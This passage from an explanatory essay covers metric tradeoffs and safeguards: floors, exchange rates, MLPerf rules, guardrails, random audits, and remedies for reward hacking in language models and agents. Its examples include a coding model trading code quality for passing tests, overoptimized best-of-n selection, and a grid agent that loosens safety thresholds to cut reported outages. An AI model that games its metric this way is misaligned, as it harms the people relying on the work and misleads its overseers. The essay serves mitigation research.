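The most useful experiment would give one model the same problems and token budget under two sets of instructions, one requiring only a patch that passes the tests and the other also requiring code that a maintainer would accept. Maintainers would then review the patches without knowing which instructions the model had received. If the second set improved acceptance without lowering the test score, the poor quality had been due to neglect, as METR's comments about better instructions suggest. If the test score fell, the model was trading code quality against passing tests, at least at that budget. Repeating the experiment with larger budgets would show whether a shortage of tokens caused the trade-off.

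This would take more problems than existing studies have used. Suppose that on problems where both versions pass the tests, maintainers accept only the old version's patch in 15% of cases and only the new version's in 10%. By the formula for paired comparisons, a study would need about 780 such problems to have an 80% chance of detecting this five-point loss, which is more than SWE-bench Verified contains. With 95 problems, the number in METR's study, and maintainers still accepting only one of the two patches in 25% of cases, the loss would have to be about 14 points for the study to have the same chance of detecting it.

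To find out whether training itself reduces quality, a developer could save copies of a model as reinforcement learning raises its test score, then compare their patches for the same problems. If the later copies' patches were accepted less often, the developer could train the model further while also rewarding quality. Restoring quality only by lowering the test score would be strong evidence that the earlier training had moved the model along a frontier between the two. If quality recovered without lowering the score, the earlier loss was unnecessary.

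A company could randomly assign some of its software teams a higher delivery target and compare their rate of failed releases with that of the other teams. The study would have to run well beyond the first two months, when the projects that adopted Cursor had their only significant gain in speed.

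## Setting floors and limiting the pressure

A test can show that a change lowered a coupled quantity, but someone still has to decide how much loss to accept. If an organization can measure the quantity, it can report it or set a minimum for it. Otherwise, it has to limit how hard people or software push the reported metric.

### Four ways to report two quantities

The reviewer in the queueing example can return files in 24 minutes and catch 79.8% of the errors, or return them in 12 minutes and catch 69.9%. The employer could report this in four ways.

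The simplest safeguard is to report the metric alongside a measure of what it is traded off against. Andrew Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, recommended this in *High Output Management* (1983). Managers who watch only their inventory tend to cut it until they run out of parts, so Grove paired inventory with the number of shortages. With a pair of numbers, the employer would have seen the reviewer's loss at once, but would still have had to judge whether the faster service was worth it.

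The employer could also publish the turnaround and the share of errors caught at every pace. This report is the most informative but takes the most work, because someone has to test each pace. It also doesn't determine which pace to use.

A third option is to report one number subject to a floor on the other. For instance, the employer could compare turnaround only among reviewers who catch at least 80% of the errors.

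The fourth is a weighted sum, such as the percentage of errors caught minus half a point for every minute of turnaround. At 24 minutes, the reviewer scores 79.8 − 12, or 67.8. If turnaround fell to 12 minutes and the share caught fell to 73.8%, the score would still be 67.8, even though the reviewer would be missing 30% more errors.

The half point is an exchange rate, but readers of the score never see it, and the person who chose it may not have thought of it that way. Even a plain average sets an exchange rate. Suppose the employer scores turnaround from 100 at zero minutes down to 0 at an hour, then averages that score with the percentage of errors caught. Each minute then counts as much as 1.7 percentage points of errors caught, and a reviewer who maximized the average would catch only 69% of the errors.

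### The price of a floor

A floor has an exchange rate too, and the employer can calculate it. Let T(s) be the turnaround at a pace of *s* minutes per file, Q(s) the share of errors caught, and *q* the floor. To find the fastest turnaround that meets the floor, mathematicians combine the two in one expression:

T(s) + m × (q − Q(s))

The number *m* is the *Lagrange multiplier*. At the best pace, a tiny change in *s* leaves the expression unchanged, so

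m = T′(s) / Q′(s)

This is how many minutes of turnaround each extra point of errors caught would cost. For the reviewer, the results are:

| Floor on errors caught | Fastest turnaround | Multiplier, in minutes per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12 minutes | 0.7 |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 2.3 |
| 85% | 45 minutes | 7.6 |
| 90% | 284 minutes | 303 |

A floor of 90% would keep the reviewer busy 96% of the time and make customers wait almost five hours, though an employer might think it only slightly stricter than 85%. A floor of 91% is impossible, because files would arrive faster than the reviewer could finish them. Someone who saw the multiplier would probably hire a second reviewer instead. A multiplier of zero means the floor adds no delay, because the fastest system would exceed it anyway.

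A weighted sum that deducts 0.43 points per minute leads to the same pace as the 80% floor, but the two rules give different results once the system improves. If new software made each minute of checking 6% more productive, a reviewer working to the floor would still catch 80% of the errors, and the whole improvement would go to the reported metric, cutting turnaround from 24.4 minutes to 20.7. A reviewer working to the weighted sum would catch 81.6% in 24.0 minutes.

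### How MLPerf compares speed

The nonprofit MLCommons runs MLPerf Inference, a standard test of how fast computers run AI models, and sets floors before it compares speed. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, each benchmark has a dataset and a quality target. In the Closed division, every company must run the same model.

The offline test sends all requests at the start and has no latency limit. In the server test, requests arrive at random, as in the M/M/1 queue. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* gives the usual score for that test as the highest arrival rate a system can handle while 99% of requests meet the limit. For Llama 2 70B, an open language model, the version 5.1 table in *Benchmark Suite Results* sets these conditions:

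| Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Word overlap with reference answers | 99% of the full-precision model's score, or 99.9% in a stricter version |
| Length of answers | More than 90% of the full-precision model's average of 294 tokens |
| Time to first token | 2 seconds, or 0.45 in the interactive test |
| Time per token after that | 200 milliseconds, or 40 in the interactive test |

The floor on length blocks an easy shortcut, since a system that cuts its answers short can finish more requests.

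MLCommons adds rules as new shortcuts appear. In version 6.0, it introduced an interactive test for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. According to NVIDIA, this test requires five times the token rate of the server test. To make that feasible, MLCommons (2026) allowed speculative decoding, in which a small component drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Because the system runs faster when the main model accepts more drafted tokens, companies must use the official drafting component and may not retrain it, compress it, or manipulate the acceptance rate. The accuracy measures stayed the same. Version 6.1 followed on September 16, 2026, and added tests of AI agents (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS*).

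The published results also show roughly how much the latency limit reduces throughput. In the version 6.0 results that StorageReview lists, a system of 288 NVIDIA chips running DeepSeek-R1 generated about 2.49 million tokens per second offline. In the server test, which requires prompt answers to randomly timed requests, it generated about 1.56 million, or 38% fewer.

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a target accuracy, as Koparkar (2026) explains in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*. The Open division of MLPerf Inference allows other models and retraining. It had no accuracy floor in 2024, according to *Submission Guidelines*, but companies still had to check their models' accuracy on the benchmark's data.

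A floor on an average can miss a concentrated loss. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, a floor at 99% of that score allows a drop of 0.8 percentage points. The model could then get every question wrong in a category that makes up 1% of the test, if it used to get 80% of those right too.

### Publishing the whole curve

A floor fixes one operating point, which may not suit every buyer. MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* describes a newer benchmark that replaces single measurements with curves of throughput against the speed each user experiences. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) quotes two of the November 2026 results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 platform:

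| Requests at once | Tokens per second in total | Tokens per second for each user | Time to first token (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |

A vendor that advertised only total throughput would quote the second row, even though few people would want a chatbot that took nine seconds to start answering.

Companies must measure at least seven points per curve, and MLCommons displays only those points, with no smooth line between them. Nutanix reports that the aim is to prevent companies from misrepresenting performance by 20% to 30%. Companies can start with a basic curve and add points as their software improves. The curves don't measure accuracy, so the benchmark also needs a quality target.

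### Guardrails in online experiments

Internet companies often test a new version of a product by randomly assigning users to the old version or the new one. They choose one metric to improve, such as purchases. They also check statistically that several *guardrail metrics*, such as loading time, crashes and cancelled subscriptions, don't get much worse, so each guardrail acts as a floor.

The company should accept a change only if the data rule out a loss larger than some tolerance, as Kaplan did for compressed language models. It should also compare each version with a fixed reference. If each release may instead be one point worse than the one before, ten releases can lose ten points without breaking the rule. MLPerf avoids this by comparing every system with the same full-precision model.

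Strict guardrails require larger tests. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that 11% to 80% would take about 2.2 times as many users. The company can keep its tests smaller by setting strict guardrails only for the quantities most likely to get worse and monitoring the rest. But it can misjudge which quantities those are, which may be why Anthropic now plans broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions.

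Manheim adds that someone has to work out how people could game each new metric, and that employees with many targets may not know which to pursue. But the first few added metrics can help a lot, even if they are crude. If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, teaching art does nothing to raise it. Just recording the hours of art classes gives the school a reason not to drop them.

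Extra metrics can also make it unclear who is responsible for the tradeoff. If one team is responsible for speed and another for accuracy, both can meet their targets without anyone deciding how much accuracy to give up for speed. One person should make that decision and record how much accuracy a given gain in speed is worth.

### When the floor becomes the target

Before the employer introduced the 80% floor, a reviewer who spent 10 minutes on each file caught 86.5% of the errors. With the floor and a bonus for turnaround, the same reviewer has a reason to speed up until the catch rate falls to 80%. Reviewers may therefore take a floor below the current catch rate as approval to let it drop.

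Manheim quotes the safety specialist Steven Shorrock's rule that a limit on a measure of efficiency "will be used as a target". Shorrock's example was the legal maximum on airline crews' working hours, which airlines came to treat as the number of hours to schedule. Manheim suggests that crews may now be more overworked than before anyone measured their hours.

One remedy is to raise the floor whenever performance improves, but then people have a reason to hide improvements. Another is to keep rewarding quality above the floor. Manheim makes a similar suggestion for climate policy, where countries that had met their emissions limits had no incentive to do more, but a moderate tax would reward every further cut. Rewarding quality above the floor in effect adds a weighted sum there, with a weight that everyone can see.

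The second metric can also become a target. Manheim describes a reading test for English six-year-olds that researchers had found useful for identifying children who needed help. It soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. Adding more tests doesn't help much if the same trick works on all of them, because a student who can cheat in mathematics can cheat in science too. A second measurement is more useful if it fails in a different way from the first. For example, an employer who checks reviewers against a list of common errors could also have an expert read a few files from scratch.

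### Weaker incentives and random audits

Holmstrom and Milgrom advise weakening the reward for the measured quantity when nobody can measure the coupled one well, sometimes to the point of paying a fixed salary. In the earlier example, the teacher's bonus was 1.5. If an hour spent on either kind of skill is worth 1 to the school and test scores contain no noise, the best bonus is 0.5. A bonus of 1.5 leaves the school and the teacher together worse off than no bonus.

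Weakening the reward works only if people do some of the unmeasured work without one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot optimizes only its score, so a weaker reward for the same score wouldn't make it protect anything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to some workers and the hard-to-measure tasks to others, under different contracts. A school could do this more easily than the reviewer's employer, who can't separate closing a file from checking it.

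Manheim would weaken incentives by rewarding people for reaching a standard instead of for every additional unit. A salesperson who gets a bonus at a fixed number of sales has less reason to pressure customers after reaching it.

If measuring the quantity is possible but expensive, the employer can audit a random sample. Suppose hurrying through a file earns the reviewer an extra dollar, the employer rechecks one file in 50, and a recheck detects hurried work 80% of the time. A penalty deters hurrying only if it exceeds 1/(0.02 × 0.8), or $62.50.

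But a careful reviewer also misses an error in one file out of five, so a single missed error isn't proof of haste. The employer has to judge the catch rate over many files, and needs to recheck about 110 to reliably tell a rate of 70% from one of 80%. At 40 files a day, that would take more than six months if the employer rechecked one file in 50, and less than six weeks at one in ten.

Audits also require that the reviewer can't predict which files the employer will choose. Manheim discusses the related methods of keeping the metric secret and choosing its weights at random or after the work is done. Both make gaming harder, but employees may find them unfair, and they learn what a secret metric is as they see what gets rewarded. Writing new exam questions each year solves part of this problem, though students still benefit from knowing what kind of questions to expect.

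### Stopping before the score misleads

Developers of language models can limit the pressure by stopping early. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-n, a common method in which the model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that a reward model scores highest.

Suppose the lower-scoring half of all answers have a true quality of 0.2 and the next 45% have a quality of 0.8. The top 5%, which the reward model overrates, have a quality of 0.4. The average quality of the chosen answer is then

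0.4 + 0.4 × 0.95ⁿ − 0.6 × 0.5ⁿ

| Answers generated | Average percentile of the winning score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 83 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 95 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 98 | 0.43 |

The developer should stop at five answers. With 50, the result is worse than using the first answer, although the score is higher than ever.

If true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, the average true quality has at most one turning point as *n* grows, which makes the best stopping point easy to find. Khalaf and colleagues claim to prove this for any true quality that stays within fixed limits, which is too broad. If the top 0.1% of answers in the example had a quality of 0.9, the average would peak at five answers, fall until about 75, then rise again and pass its first peak at about 900.

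Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point by solving

∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where *u* is the percentile of an answer's score and r(u) is its true quality. To estimate r(u), the developer needs a sample of answers with both the reward model's score and a trustworthy rating. The developer has to collect this sample only once, but would presumably need a new one after changing the model or the task. Where nobody can judge true quality at all, the method doesn't apply.

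In one experiment, the reward model was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about 50 answers per prompt, a softer selection rule, which favored high scores without always taking the highest, raised true quality by about 10% over best-of-n. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, which they treated as the truth. Choosing the right amount of pressure again avoided the decline in true quality. When a small reward model always disagreed with the larger one, it was best not to select at all.

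### Preparing for the worst reward

Another approach is to assume that the metric is only loosely related to what people want. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start with a *reference policy*, a way of behaving that people already trust. They assume that the proxy (the metric) and the true reward (what people want) have a correlation of *r* when the system follows that policy. Many possible true rewards fit this assumption, so they train the system to do as well as possible under whichever one gives it the lowest score.

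If a new policy raises the proxy by *g* standard deviations, the true reward changes by at least

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

standard deviations. Here χ² measures how far the new behavior departs from the reference policy, and is 0 if nothing changes. Suppose *r* is 0.4. A cautious policy with a *g* of 1 and a χ² of 1.1 is guaranteed to gain at least 0.11. A bolder one with a *g* of 2 and a χ² of 5 could lose 0.12, even though it doubles the gain in the proxy.

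The guarantee covers only situations that the reference policy sometimes encounters. Elsewhere, the proxy gives no information about the true reward, and the worst case has no limit. The developer also has to choose *r*, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to find the best value. For each of five simulated tasks, they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for managing blood sugar.

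Their method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that penalizes departures from the reference policy, and remained competitive on the true reward. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the speed and acceleration of cars. This shows the developer which features are most exposed when the proxy is optimized. But the advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features that weren't included, and an unmeasured quantity is often such a feature.

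### Limits on capability and impact

Marklund and colleagues propose limiting what the system can do. They describe a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns a reward for preventing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent could reduce outages by loosening the safety thresholds, which would risk a much larger blackout. The designers could forbid this trick, but they couldn't list every other one in advance.

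They prove that, however little information a proxy contains about human preferences, optimizing it can beat the best policy that uses no such information, if the proxy and the level of pressure are chosen well. This requires that some of the policies tied for best without that information turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't identify the right proxy or level of pressure, so a developer can't use it to certify a particular system. In practice, developers keep a model close to its original behavior or stop training early. Both also limit how much good the system can do.

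Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider limiting side effects instead. If the robot must keep every attribute the proxy omits exactly where it started, and the proxy values the other attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In their recommendation example, the robot under this limit would stop at the best possible total of 20 instead of lowering diversity and well-being to raise the proxy further.

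This remedy requires the robot to protect attributes that the designers may never have thought to list. It also blocks useful trades. If the system had started on the frontier, with revenue and engagement at 3 and diversity and well-being at 6.4, the robot could not have changed anything, and the total would have stayed at 18.8.

Their other remedy is to revise the objective at regular intervals. Each time, people find the attributes where more resources would currently do the most good and tell the robot to optimize those. Each round improves the total if the robot works slowly enough and lowers an omitted attribute only when this helps the proxy. Without that last condition, a robot could ruin diversity for a negligible gain in revenue before anyone reacted, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off immediately.

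Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. In each round, people choose the attributes with the most and the least to gain from extra resources and let the robot trade one against the other while everything else stays fixed. If the four attributes start at 3, 3, 6.4 and 6.4, the first round could bring revenue and diversity to 5 each, and the second could do the same for engagement and well-being, raising the total to 20. The proof assumes that returns diminish, that people can see every attribute well enough to rank them, and that people can change the robot's instructions without interference.

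Cattle breeders similarly revised their objective by adding fertility to the national index, but only after fertility had declined for decades. Frequent revision helps only if someone checks the omitted quantities between rounds.

### Before approving a change

A team that wants to approve a change because it improved a reported metric can work through these steps:

1. Name the quantity most likely to have paid for the improvement. Manheim recommends imagining that the metric has already failed and asking how people gamed it.
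2. Measure both quantities for the old and new versions, and compare them at the same level of the metric.
3. Check the coupled quantity against a fixed floor, with enough cases to rule out a loss larger than the tolerance.
4. Look separately at rare and difficult cases, which an average can hide.
5. Write down the exchange rate and the name of the person who accepted it.
6. If nobody can measure the coupled quantity, weaken the reward or make a smaller change, and have experts audit a random sample.
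7. Keep the old version available, and set a date to review the metric and its floor.
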